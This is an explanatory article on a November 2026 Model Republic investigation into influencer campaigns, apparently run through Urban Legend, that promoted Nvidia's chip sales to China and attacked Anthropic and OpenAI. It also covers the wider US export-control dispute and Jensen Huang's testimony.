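# The November 2026 report on paid influencers, Nvidia's China chip sales and attacks on Anthropic

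## The report and the dispute over selling AI chips to China

Philip Dowdell's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* appeared in Model Republic on 16 November 2026. Dowdell reports that for more than a year someone has likely paid over 80 influencers on X (formerly Twitter) to endorse and link to a series of articles, most of them favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles defended the American company Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China. Others attacked the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI, or "AI doomers", a dismissive name for people who expect AI to end in disaster. The Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of the big AI companies, publishes Model Republic.

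The word "likely" is Dowdell's, who also says only that the campaigns appear to have run through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company that declined to comment. Dowdell observed that the posts used tracked links, which pass through an intermediate address that records which influencer and which campaign produced the click. Several signs connect that address with Urban Legend. Payment is an inference from those links, the company's standard terms and earlier reporting on how it pays people. The client behind most of the campaigns is not publicly known.

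Dowdell counts all the tracked posts that promote one web address as a single campaign. At least two dozen of these campaigns concern AI, a small part of what Urban Legend appears to handle. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI are "woke" and out of step with the Trump administration, and that the administration is right about China and chips. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. The latest campaign ended on 10 November.

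Dowdell also connects some of the campaigns with two dark-money groups, which can spend on politics without naming their donors. One post, labelled as an ad, mentioned the first group, Build American AI. That group has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must report its donors. Its backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, which relays reporting by WIRED, also ties Build American AI to a political fund backed by tech industry money. The second group, Innovation Council Action, dates from March 2026 and has links to David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. The evidence connecting this group to the campaigns is thinner. It includes the fact that some campaigns promoted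 articles by the group's senior policy adviser, Jordan Schachtel, but somebody else who liked the articles could have paid for that.

Other outlets dropped much of this caution when they picked up the story. Radauskas (2026) kept "allegedly" in the summary of *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, but the headline presents payment as a fact. The headline of Udinmwen (2026), *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export*, does the same, and according to the summary, more than 80 influencers took money to promote chip exports to China. That goes beyond Dowdell's article by presenting an inference as a finding and attributing the total for all the AI campaigns to the chip posts alone.

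### What the export controls restrict

AI chips are processors that do many simple calculations at the same time. Developers train and run AI models on thousands of these chips connected in data centres, and the amount of computing power (often called "compute") a developer can get strongly affects how good its models are. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Chinese AI companies want to buy them, and for about four years the US government has repeatedly changed its rules on which ones they can buy.

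Export controls are rules on which goods a seller may send to which countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules for chips, and companies must apply to it for a licence to ship controlled items. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a progressive expansion of controls on advanced chips since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The aim is to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models for military and civilian purposes.

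The rules require a licence for chips above certain performance thresholds, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) explained that Washington rarely granted one for China. Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for Chinese customers to stay under the thresholds. Each time Washington tightened them, Nvidia designed an even slower chip. The Trump administration stopped sales of the last of these chips, the H20, in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer.

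The H200 is a full-strength data centre chip, one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell line. Under the earlier rules, US officials refused licences to send it to China by default. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a 25% cut. Model Republic's earlier article on the subject, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, dates the formal approval to 14 January 2026. Nvidia still needs a licence for H200 sales, but officials now judge applications case by case.

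Chinese buyers also need their own government to tolerate the purchases. GamersNexus noted that China's internet regulator had called some American chips a security risk and had asked about hidden back doors in them. But Beijing also publicly objects to being refused the chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the Chinese government's reaction to restrictions proposed in Congress that July.

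### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The H200 decision was the administration's alone. Brian Mast, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to change that. The bill would treat exports of advanced AI chips to US adversaries much like arms sales. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* dates its introduction to December 2025.

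Mast's bill is modeled on the process Congress uses to review large arms sales. The administration must notify Congress before such a sale, and Congress then has a fixed period, usually 30 days, to pass a joint resolution forbidding it. The president can veto the resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. This makes a sale hard to block, but the process makes each sale public and gives committee chairs bargaining power. Under Mast's bill, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the administration would have to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced chips to countries such as China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and members would have a set time to review the sale and block it. The bill also contains safeguards meant to stop exported chips from strengthening those countries' armed forces.

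Several Republican committee chairs co-sponsored the bill. Microsoft endorsed it, as did two think tanks, the conservative American Compass and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which is hawkish on China. The split is therefore within the Republican party, which may be why someone would want to pay right-wing influencers in particular. Right-wing accounts began posting heavily against the bill on 15 January, the day after the H200 approval.

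### Where Nvidia and Anthropic stand

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 put its revenue from China, including Hong Kong, at about $17 billion, or 13% of the total, even though its best chips were already off the market there. When Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip to China that April, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to the company if it could compete there. That is well over a third of Nvidia's worldwide revenue in fiscal 2025. Its worldwide sales have grown much larger since, so China matters less to its survival than it once did, but these sums are still very large compared with the price of any influencer campaign.

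Nvidia wants to sell AI chips to China. It argues publicly that Chinese developers should build on American technology, and that a ban mostly helps Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and its rival AMD were also lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the annual defence bill.

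Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for them in public since at least January 2025, and a year later compared selling such chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the controls it favours on security grounds would also hold back some of its rivals.

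Anthropic and Nvidia have argued directly over chip sales to China. In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had moved chips into China in fake pregnancy bumps and alongside live lobsters, and Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate instead of telling "tall tales". But Anthropic uses Nvidia's chips, and in November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

### The rule of 19 November

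Dowdell's article came out on 16 November, the same day the Bureau of Industry and Security filed a new rule on remote access to chips for public inspection. The rule took effect three days later. Older controls concentrated on physical shipments, which left Chinese companies that could not import a chip a good deal of room to rent time on one in a country such as Malaysia. The Bureau states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop the use of data centres in third countries to get round the restrictions. Oddly for a Commerce Department rule, the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

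According to Morrison Foerster, the main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. That is small for frontier AI, where a single training cluster can hold tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so operators cannot get under the threshold simply by spreading a customer over several sites.

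Data centres that were already selling this much compute to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where officials see a risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Customers with US headquarters are exempt from these requirements. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in its last days and the Trump administration declined to enforce.

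### The defence bill

Congress has meanwhile been working on its own restrictions through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so legislators try to attach measures that might not pass alone. Chow reported a move in July to include three export control measures aimed at China, and Mills names the AI OVERWATCH Act as one added that month.

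The last obstacle to adding three chip bills to the defence package seems to have gone on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws partly on Bloomberg, reported that Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include them that day, and that no other lawmaker still had to approve. According to the article, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, a blunter measure than the case-by-case review that Mast's bill became known for. The ban would not cover the H200, an older chip that Washington would continue to license individually. Congressional leaders had not released the package's text as of 4 December, and Faisal's account is second-hand, so the details could easily turn out differently.

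### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

Nvidia announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned as chief executive and left the board, and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would run the company in the meantime. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) recounts that the resignation followed reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Dowdell's article was published four days after the announcement, so it calls Huang Nvidia's former chief executive. The most recent campaign in Dowdell's data had ended two days before the resignation, so the posts were not a response to it.

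Huang's absence was short. The board's chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, but it reinstated him within days (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump publicly called for Huang's return on 22 November, and the board voted unanimously for it the next day. Nvidia said that input from senior levels of the US government had satisfied it that there was no national security risk. The company also has a new board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

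At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, Huang told Scott with regret that smugglers do seem to be getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (quoted in NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Nvidia had denied this for years. Huang maintained that Nvidia itself follows the export rules and cannot control where its chips go after it sells them. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had employed the woman in the reports. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

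Senators of both parties were hostile. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors to justify sales to China, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Scott was nearly as critical, and complained in particular that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, which are all on the new rule's list. The administration has taken Huang's side. Trump said on the day of the reinstatement that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct, and *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that Huang disclosed two phone calls from the president during the break from the job. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does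 not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

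## How the posts were paid for and traced

Anyone who wants right-wing commentators to defend chip sales to China can hire an influencer marketing company, which keeps a roster of people with large followings and sells clients access to them. Urban Legend is one such company and specialises in political and social causes. Dowdell's inference about payment depends on the strength of the evidence about how the company does business and about the links in the posts.

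### Urban Legend and its founders

Ory Rinat and Sondra Clark started Urban Legend after working in Donald Trump's first White House. Clark directed marketing and campaigns there until February 2020, and Rinat was chief digital officer until that June, according to Axios' *Trump campaign enlisted influencer marketing firm* (2021). Rinat became the company's chief executive and Clark its president. Rinat had earlier run digital strategy at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and helped launch a consultancy for the publisher of The Atlantic, according to *Ory Rinat*, a profile from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC).

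Trump's re-election campaign was an early source of money. Axios found in federal filings that the campaign paid nearly $1.8 million in the second half of 2020 to Legendary Campaigns, which Clark described as Urban Legend's politically focused affiliate. The filings listed the purpose only as "online advertising". Clark did not answer Axios' questions about which influencers the affiliate had paid or what they had posted.

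In 2021 a spokesperson for the company told HuffPost that it had more than 500 influencers and that brands had launched 175 campaigns on its platform in the past year. According to a more recent job listing, it has 46 employees.

Model Republic calls Urban Legend a right-wing firm. That description fits the founders' careers and the early clients that Axios could identify, which included Heritage Action for America and a Republican candidate for Congress. But the company's spokesperson told HuffPost that it worked with creators of all political persuasions and named progressive causes among its busiest areas. In one job advertisement, Urban Legend gave public health and climate advocacy as examples of the causes it promotes. Dowdell also found that its campaigns sometimes conflict with each other. Urban Legend seems to be closer to a marketplace than to an advocacy group, in which case the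 AI campaigns are poor evidence of what its managers think about Nvidia or Anthropic.

### From the client to the creator

A client, which Urban Legend calls an advertiser, sets up a campaign and chooses the result it will pay for. The spokesperson gave HuffPost the examples of newsletter sign-ups, event registrations and visits to a landing page. The client pays for each result, and the creator who produced it earns a fee. A cap on the number of results keeps the cost within budget.

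Creators can join the platform only by invitation. Urban Legend's *Creator Success Manager*, a job advertisement, describes staff who recruit creators with "authenticity, audience trust, and reach", explain the system to them and match them with campaigns that suit their values and audience. In another advertisement, Urban Legend says that its managers "assign" creators to campaigns, but also that creators control which issues they promote and what they post. Presumably the staff suggest campaigns and the creators can decline. A commentator who took money to promote an article on chip exports may therefore have agreed with it already.

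The creator then receives a personal tracked link and writes a post around it. Bloggers who recommend products have had similar arrangements with online shops for decades, usually earning a commission on each sale. A shop can see whether it sold anything, but someone who promotes an opinion article mostly learns how many people opened it.

Dowdell found the contract terms in the code of Urban Legend's web app, a copy of which the Internet Archive had saved on 1 December 2023. A web app sends the user's browser a file that holds the program and often much of the text it displays, so anyone could read the agreement with creators. Model Republic quotes the agreement's central term, under which creators receive fees for "Conversions", the results the client pays for. Urban Legend decides how to track them. The investigation also cites an earlier WIRED article, *Meet the Lobbyist Next Door*, as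 reporting that Urban Legend pays creators per click or action.

These terms are older than the campaigns about chip sales, and the company could have changed them since, but nothing suggests that it has stopped paying by results. In its recent advertisement, the company still tells creators that they can champion causes and "get paid for it", and describes the campaigns as "action-based".

### Fees per conversion and flat fees

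Nobody has published what creators earned from the AI campaigns. The best public figures come from 2021, when HuffPost investigated right-wing meme accounts on Instagram, many of which belonged to teenagers. Urban Legend coordinated a campaign there for GETTR, a social network launched by the former Trump aide Jason Miller. Account owners earned $0.85 for each person who used their link, up to 25,000 people, or $21,250 per account.

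HuffPost also described a flat-fee deal in which account owners said they earned around $400 per post for running ads for the bedding company MyPillow, through a different marketing firm. At GETTR's rate, an account needed about 470 conversions to earn as much. An account would probably prefer GETTR's terms only if it had a large and eager audience.

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose a client offers $0.60 for each visit to an article and three creators promote it:

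- The first creator's post reaches 200,000 people and one in 200 clicks, which makes 1,000 visits and $600.
- The second reaches 20,000 people, who click at the same rate. That makes 100 visits and $60.
- The third reaches 500 people. Nobody clicks, and the creator earns nothing.

The client pays $660 in fees for 1,100 visits, plus whatever the marketing company charges. At a flat fee of $300 per post, it would have paid $900 for the same visits, including $300 for a post that nobody clicked. The fee per conversion also depends heavily on what counts as a conversion. If the client wanted newsletter sign-ups and one visitor in 20 signed up, the first creator would produce only 50 conversions, and the fee would have to be $12 each for the creator to earn the same $600.

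All three posts look alike to an outsider. Each has a tracked link from the same campaign, and the links don't show that one creator made $600 and another made nothing.

When creators are paid per conversion, they bear the risk of a dull post instead of the client. This arrangement rewards them for whatever makes people click, which on political X tends to be outrage. It also gives them a reason to cheat, such as by using software to click on their own links. Urban Legend told HuffPost that it deactivates the accounts of influencers who try to manipulate their results. HuffPost also saw emails in which a high-school student accused the company of unfairly withholding payment and denied having broken any terms. The company did not comment directly on the matter.

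Most important for Dowdell's investigation, a fee per conversion requires a link that identifies the creator. A client who pays a flat fee of $400 for a post doesn't need such a link to check that the post went up, so an influencer who takes flat fees may leave no technical trace.

### The redirect chain

The links in the posts on X mostly begin with bit.ly, the address of a popular service that turns long web addresses into short ones. A click then sets off the following steps:

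1. The reader's browser contacts Bitly's server, which has no page to show and replies with another address. The browser goes there at once.
2. The new address is usually at mycreator.studio and contains a code for the creator and the campaign. The server there can record the visit under that code, and it also replies with another address.
3. The browser opens the promoted page. In many cases the page's address now ends with a tag that names "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. Website owners use such tags to see in their own statistics where their readers come from.

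All of this takes a fraction of a second, and most readers will never notice it. Free tools can follow a link one step at a time and print each address along the way, so this part of the investigation is easy to repeat as long as the links still work.

Model Republic points out that click tracking is routine online. Newsletters, shops and news sites all do it. Dowdell thinks these links are notable because an intermediary, rather than the destination site, tracks the clicks. A marketing company has good reason to do this, because it has to bill the client and pay dozens of creators, and it can't do either with another website's visitor statistics.

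An intermediary can count visits without the promoted site's help. Sign-ups and donations are harder to count because they happen after the reader has left the tracking address, so someone at the destination normally has to report them. Most of the promoted AI pages were articles, so the client probably paid for visits. If so, a publisher may not have known that its article was being promoted this way. The tracked links alone are not evidence against the articles' writers, although some articles show separate signs that a client bought the articles as well as the promotion.

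### What Dowdell counted

Dowdell looked for posts on X whose shortened links passed through similar intermediate addresses and found over 8,000 that went through mycreator.studio. Most of them had nothing to do with AI, so this figure does not show that the 80 or so influencers in the AI campaigns published 8,000 paid posts on AI.

Dowdell and Urban Legend also count campaigns differently. Dowdell counts web addresses, while Urban Legend's figure of 175 counted whatever its clients launched. A client promoting four articles would add four campaigns to Dowdell's total but might have placed only one order, so two dozen campaigns could have come from as many clients or from only a handful.

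Some paid posts are probably missing from the data. Influencers also share these links on Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and Truth Social, though most of the activity seems to be on X. The meme accounts that HuffPost watched on Instagram tended to remove sponsored posts after one to three days, and if influencers on X do the same, a later search will miss some posts. The method would also miss flat-fee posts without a tracked link. But the total could include a few accounts that nobody paid.

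Model Republic names Donald Trump Jr. and Kash Patel, now the director of the FBI, among the wider pool of influencers, and reports that both stopped posting Urban Legend links in November 2024. That was more than a year before President Trump allowed H200 sales to China, so neither used these links to promote that decision.

### Why the tracking address points to Urban Legend

The best evidence connecting mycreator.studio with Urban Legend comes from an older address, exc.to. In 2022, WIRED identified exc.to, a custom short address that ran on Bitly's service, as one that Urban Legend used in influencer campaigns. Dowdell found that exc.to links were already sending readers through mycreator.studio in 2021. One creator who used links of this kind had confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend.

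This connects the tracking address in the AI posts with a person who admitted to working with the company. The older links predate the H200 dispute by years, so nobody could have created them to embarrass Nvidia's supporters.

The "urban_legend" tags are more direct evidence but easier to fake. No system checks the name in such a tag, so a rival or a prankster could add Urban Legend's name to a link. It seems much less likely that anyone would do this to many links, from many accounts and for many unrelated clients, especially as the links also pass through the same tracking address.

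A more serious possibility is that mycreator.studio belongs to a software company that rents its tracking system to several marketing firms, as some companies do. The AI posts might then have come from one of Urban Legend's competitors. Dowdell replies that no link includes another source's name without also including Urban Legend's. If several firms shared the address, some of their names should appear without Urban Legend's. Dowdell's finding is good evidence but not proof, because only some of the links have tags and a second firm might not use them.

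Somebody registered mycreator.studio on 29 May 2021, about a year after Rinat left the White House. The date is consistent with Dowdell's theory but adds little support to it. The company was running campaigns by then and needed a way to track them, but many other web addresses also date from that spring. An address much older than the company would have been a problem for the theory.

The evidence that Urban Legend uses this address is very strong and comes mostly from the exc.to links. The evidence that nobody else uses it is weaker, and Dowdell writes only that it "appears to be exclusively used" by the company.

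### From a tracked link to a payment

A link through Urban Legend's tracking address does not prove that the person who posted it was paid. The most obvious innocent explanation is that they liked the article and copied the link from a paid creator's post, perhaps without knowing it was commercial. Clicks on the copied link then count towards the first creator's fees. Paid posts do spread this way. HuffPost reported that Donald Trump Jr. shared some of the meme accounts' ads for the Trump campaign in 2020 and greatly increased their reach, and it did not suggest that anybody paid for that.

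The creator codes offer a way to test this. If an account's links carry the same creator's code across campaigns, and no other account uses that code, the links are almost certainly the account's own. If two accounts share a code, one probably copied the other. Even without the codes, copying is a reasonable explanation for an account's single tracked post, but a very poor one for dozens of tracked posts on unrelated subjects. Dowdell published a data explorer with the article, which should make it easier for others to examine individual posts.

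Some creators may have used their own links and earned nothing, like the third one in the example above. Others may have posted after a campaign reached its cap, or lost their fees in a dispute. Calling these creators "paid" would be inaccurate, strictly speaking, but most readers would still want to know that they posted under an arrangement that offered money for clicks.

Some creators may also have promoted the articles for free and used the links only to measure their reach. However, there is no evidence that Urban Legend offers unpaid campaigns for causes that creators care about, and its advertisements and contract terms are all about paying people.

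If another marketing firm used the same tracking address, Dowdell would have been wrong to name Urban Legend as the organiser. But the influencers would probably still have been paid, since such firms have little other reason to count each creator's clicks separately.

Two public posts also support the inference. Kaya Jones, an influencer who shared over a hundred of the tracked links, including some on AI, posted an invitation that began "Wanna be a paid influencer?" and added a referral link to Urban Legend's website. Model Republic treats this as confirmation of the relationship. It is good evidence that Jones belonged to the programme and knew that it paid, but it doesn't show that Jones was paid for any particular post or that the other 80 or so influencers were members. The second is the AI post that mentioned Build American AI and was labelled as an ad. The influencer who labelled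 it more or less admitted to being paid, which suggests that other people who posted links from the same campaign had the same deal.

The missing labels on most of the other posts are weak evidence of whether those posts were paid for. An unpaid post would have no label, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that, according to creators, some political campaigns had asked them to hide that they were being paid. Nearly all of the dozens of meme ads in HuffPost's investigation lacked a label, including most of those for GETTR, even though Urban Legend says it requires its influencers to follow applicable disclosure rules.

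Dowdell's "likely" therefore seems about right, and may be too cautious for the group as a whole. It would be a strange coincidence if most of these accounts had used a marketing company's payment links for more than a year without being paid. The claim is weaker for any single account. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 80 influencers had a 95% chance of having received money, independently of the others. On average, about 76 would have taken payment, but the chance that all 80 did would be under 2%. It is therefore quite safe to say that most of the influencers took money, but saying so of a particular person with two or three tracked posts needs more evidence.

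### Which records would settle it

Urban Legend could resolve most of the uncertainty. If its system works as the contract terms describe, it must have a record of how many conversions each creator produced in each campaign, what it paid them and which client covered the cost. The company refused to comment to Model Republic. In 2021 it also told HuffPost in general terms how it pays creators, but would not discuss specific campaigns or confirm that it had worked for Trump's campaign. A marketing company with confidentiality agreements would probably refuse to comment whether Dowdell was right or wrong, so its refusal is weak evidence either way.

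Creators also have records, such as a payment notice, a bank statement or the tax form that US companies send to contractors. Any of these would show that an influencer received money from Urban Legend, and a payment notice might also name the campaign. Creators can also acknowledge payment themselves. Associated Press' *Right-wing influencers hyped anti-Ukraine videos made by a TV producer* concerned a video series unrelated to AI. The producer had hired a digital marketing firm to publicise the series, and Associated Press could report payment as a fact because at least one creator acknowledged it.

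Internal documents are even better evidence. HuffPost was able to report that Urban Legend coordinated the GETTR ads because someone had given it the company's documents about them. A similar leak about the AI campaigns would replace several steps of Dowdell's inference.

Public filings are less likely to help. Candidates and political committees must report what they spend, which is how Axios found the $1.8 million from Trump's campaign and how The New York Times recently found payments from candidates to influencers. But as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, those filings often show only the payment to a middleman. The Trump campaign's filings listed a payment to Legendary Campaigns but not the influencers who presumably received part of it. An article in favour of chip exports need not involve a candidate, and a company that pays to promote one does not normally have to report the expense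 to election officials. A nonprofit group's annual tax return lists its highest-paid contractors, usually many months after the end of the year. If Urban Legend appeared in one, the return would connect the company with a client but would not show which influencers took the money or which posts it bought.

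## What the promoted articles and posts said

Apart from the attacks on "woke" AI companies and the articles on China and chips, the campaigns Model Republic found mostly defended the industry or opposed regulation in other ways. The three articles that urged caution are a reason not to assume that one client was behind all the campaigns, since supporters of AI regulation can hire Urban Legend as easily as opponents can.

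### "Woke AI Exposed"

"Woke AI Exposed" is a page on the website of Consumers' Research, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as left-wing politics in business. The group also publishes "Woke Alerts" about particular companies. The Center Square's *Consumer protection organization warns of partnership between two 'woke' tech companies* covered one about Anthropic and the software company Salesforce, which had just expanded their partnership. The alert is separate from the promoted page but is an example of how the group argues.

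Consumers' Research claimed in the alert that Claude "almost exclusively skews its responses to promote far left ideology". It also objected to Anthropic's "deep ties" to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It quoted a New York Times article saying that many of Anthropic's early employees belonged to the movement. It criticized Salesforce for its benefits for transgender staff and its climate targets. Will Hild, the group's executive director, concluded that customers of the two companies were being drawn into a political project.

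Most of the claims in the promoted articles and posts are about what the companies' staff believe and how Salesforce treats its employees. Only the claim about Claude's answers is about something a user would see, and researchers have since tested it.

### The campaigns that favoured Nvidia

Upward News, a conservative newsletter, published an unsigned article titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance" that praised the sale of H200 chips to China. The title presents the sales as a way for America to stay ahead, which is also how Nvidia defends them.

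Another campaign promoted Nvidia's letter on open-weights AI. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download it and run it on their own chips. The letter is probably the one that Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed, which *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) covered in July. Nvidia has a commercial reason to like open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips. If this is the same letter, some influencers were promoting a document that OpenAI had signed while other campaigns attacked OpenAI as woke. That would make more sense if the campaigns came from several clients with different aims than from a single client with a consistent plan.

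A third campaign promoted an interview with Jensen Huang. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. His articles matter mostly as a clue to who may have paid for the promotion.

### Signs that someone bought the articles

Model Republic also found signs that clients had paid for some of the articles themselves. The clearest comes from Trending Politics, a conservative news site that had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". The site applied those labels itself, so there is little doubt that somebody paid for the four articles. The simplest explanation is that the client who paid influencers to promote an article also bought it, but the labels don't identify the buyer. The fifth piece may have been an ordinary article that a client liked.

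The evidence about Lyceum, a site that launched in June 2026, is more circumstantial. Every policy editorial it published without a byline in its first two months was tied to an Urban Legend campaign. This suggests that somebody planned the editorials and the promotion together, though the evidence would be stronger with 30 editorials than with three. But Lyceum could have hired Urban Legend itself to find readers for its new site, in which case nobody would have bought the editorials. Model Republic adds that the account's other editorials appear to be largely AI-generated. That is a reason to doubt the site's quality, but it is very weak evidence of payment, since plenty of people now publish AI-written text without being paid to.

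Upward News sells "native editorial advertisements", which are ads that look like ordinary articles. Its unsigned piece on the H200 fits that description, but news sites also publish unsigned articles of their own. The timing is better evidence that it was an ad. Urban Legend's first link to the piece was created within two and a half hours of publication, and before that a client had to choose the page and Urban Legend had to set up the campaign. This could happen in an afternoon, but it is much easier if the client knows the article is coming. The client could still have been Upward News itself, or someone who was watching for favourable coverage and acted quickly.

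None of the three sites answered Model Republic's requests for comment. Evidence of payment does not show whether an article's argument is right, and many people with no known connection to the campaigns make the same arguments.

### The case for selling chips to China

Nvidia and David Sacks are the best-known supporters of the sales. International Intrigue's *Trump's China chip reversal* describes their aim as getting China "hooked on the US tech stack" to weaken its drive for self-sufficiency. A tech stack is the chips and software that developers build on. Most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips, so switching suppliers means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, fewer of them will rewrite their code for Huawei's chips, and Huawei will have fewer customers to fund its next chip.

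Huang has evidence that bans push customers away. TechRadar's *Trump set to allow Nvidia H200 chips to be exported to China* reported that Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market, and that Huang said this share had nearly vanished during 2025. Nvidia also used the fear of losing customers to persuade the administration. Berman's *Nvidia warned US officials that Huawei could dominate global chip market* reported that the company warned officials about Huawei's rapid progress, especially its new processor, the Ascend 950PR.

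The administration apparently accepted a related argument, that Huawei already sells comparable AI systems, so an H200 adds less to the security risk than it seems to. Outlook Business' *Trump Greenlights Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China to Counter Huawei* gives this as the basis for the decision. Huawei's individual chips are slower, but its CloudMatrix 384 system makes up for this by connecting 384 of them, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent Blackwell system. The Huawei system uses several times as much electricity, which China can supply, but Huawei also has to manufacture more than five times as many chips for each system, and its factories can't buy the most advanced Western equipment.

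In a post quoted by DW, Trump wrote that chip sales to China, with the government's 25% cut, would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers. Huang has said that Nvidia needs revenue from China to help pay for research in the United States. His argument was more plausible when Nvidia was smaller. In fiscal 2025, its revenue from China exceeded its research budget of about $13 billion. Its worldwide sales have since grown so much that a lack of money is unlikely to be holding back its research.

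The January 2026 rules also include safeguards, according to an Associated Press report in The Republic. An outside party must review the chips before export, Nvidia must keep enough supply for American customers, China may buy no more than half as many chips as American customers buy, and Chinese buyers may not use the chips for military purposes.

In June 2026, supporters of the sales gained another example of how restrictions can backfire, after the administration put two new Anthropic models under export controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that foreign customers would conclude that relying on American AI was unwise. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Fortune (2026) the move was great for China, which has "their own silicon and their own software". But Shah also said Chinese developers are obviously not on the cutting edge because of the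 export controls, which is the main claim of people who want to keep the controls.

### The case against

Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and now works for Anthropic, made the opposing case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in December 2025. Chhabra (2025) testified that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. Washington can control this access because American companies and their allies make the best chips and much of the equipment needed to produce them, but it can do little about how many engineers China trains or how many power stations it builds.

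The decision allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is roughly ten times as fast as the H20 it had previously been allowed to sell, according to International Intrigue. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the sales could "risk turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance", Eastern Mirror reported. Brian Mast, the Republican who introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, regards likely customers such as Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

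A plea agreement by the American company Cadence Design Systems gives some idea of how easily a civilian buyer could pass computing power to the armed forces. Cadence admitted that its employees had transferred sensitive chip design technology to a Chinese university. Fortune (2026) reported in May that US officials believe the university uses American technology to build supercomputers for nuclear and military simulations. The case involved design technology rather than AI chips, but the use of AI chips is also hard to monitor. Once a chip is running in a Chinese data centre, neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department can easily check what it is calculating, so the ban on military use depends heavily on the buyer's honesty.

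Smuggling is probably the best evidence that Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips badly. In September, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) described how Chinese firms get round the rules. In November, *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) used corporate records to link Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer that senators asked Huang about, to past Chinese state investment. These links don't prove that Megaspeed sent chips to China. But buyers would be unlikely to take legal risks to get billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's products if Huawei's were just as good and easy to get.

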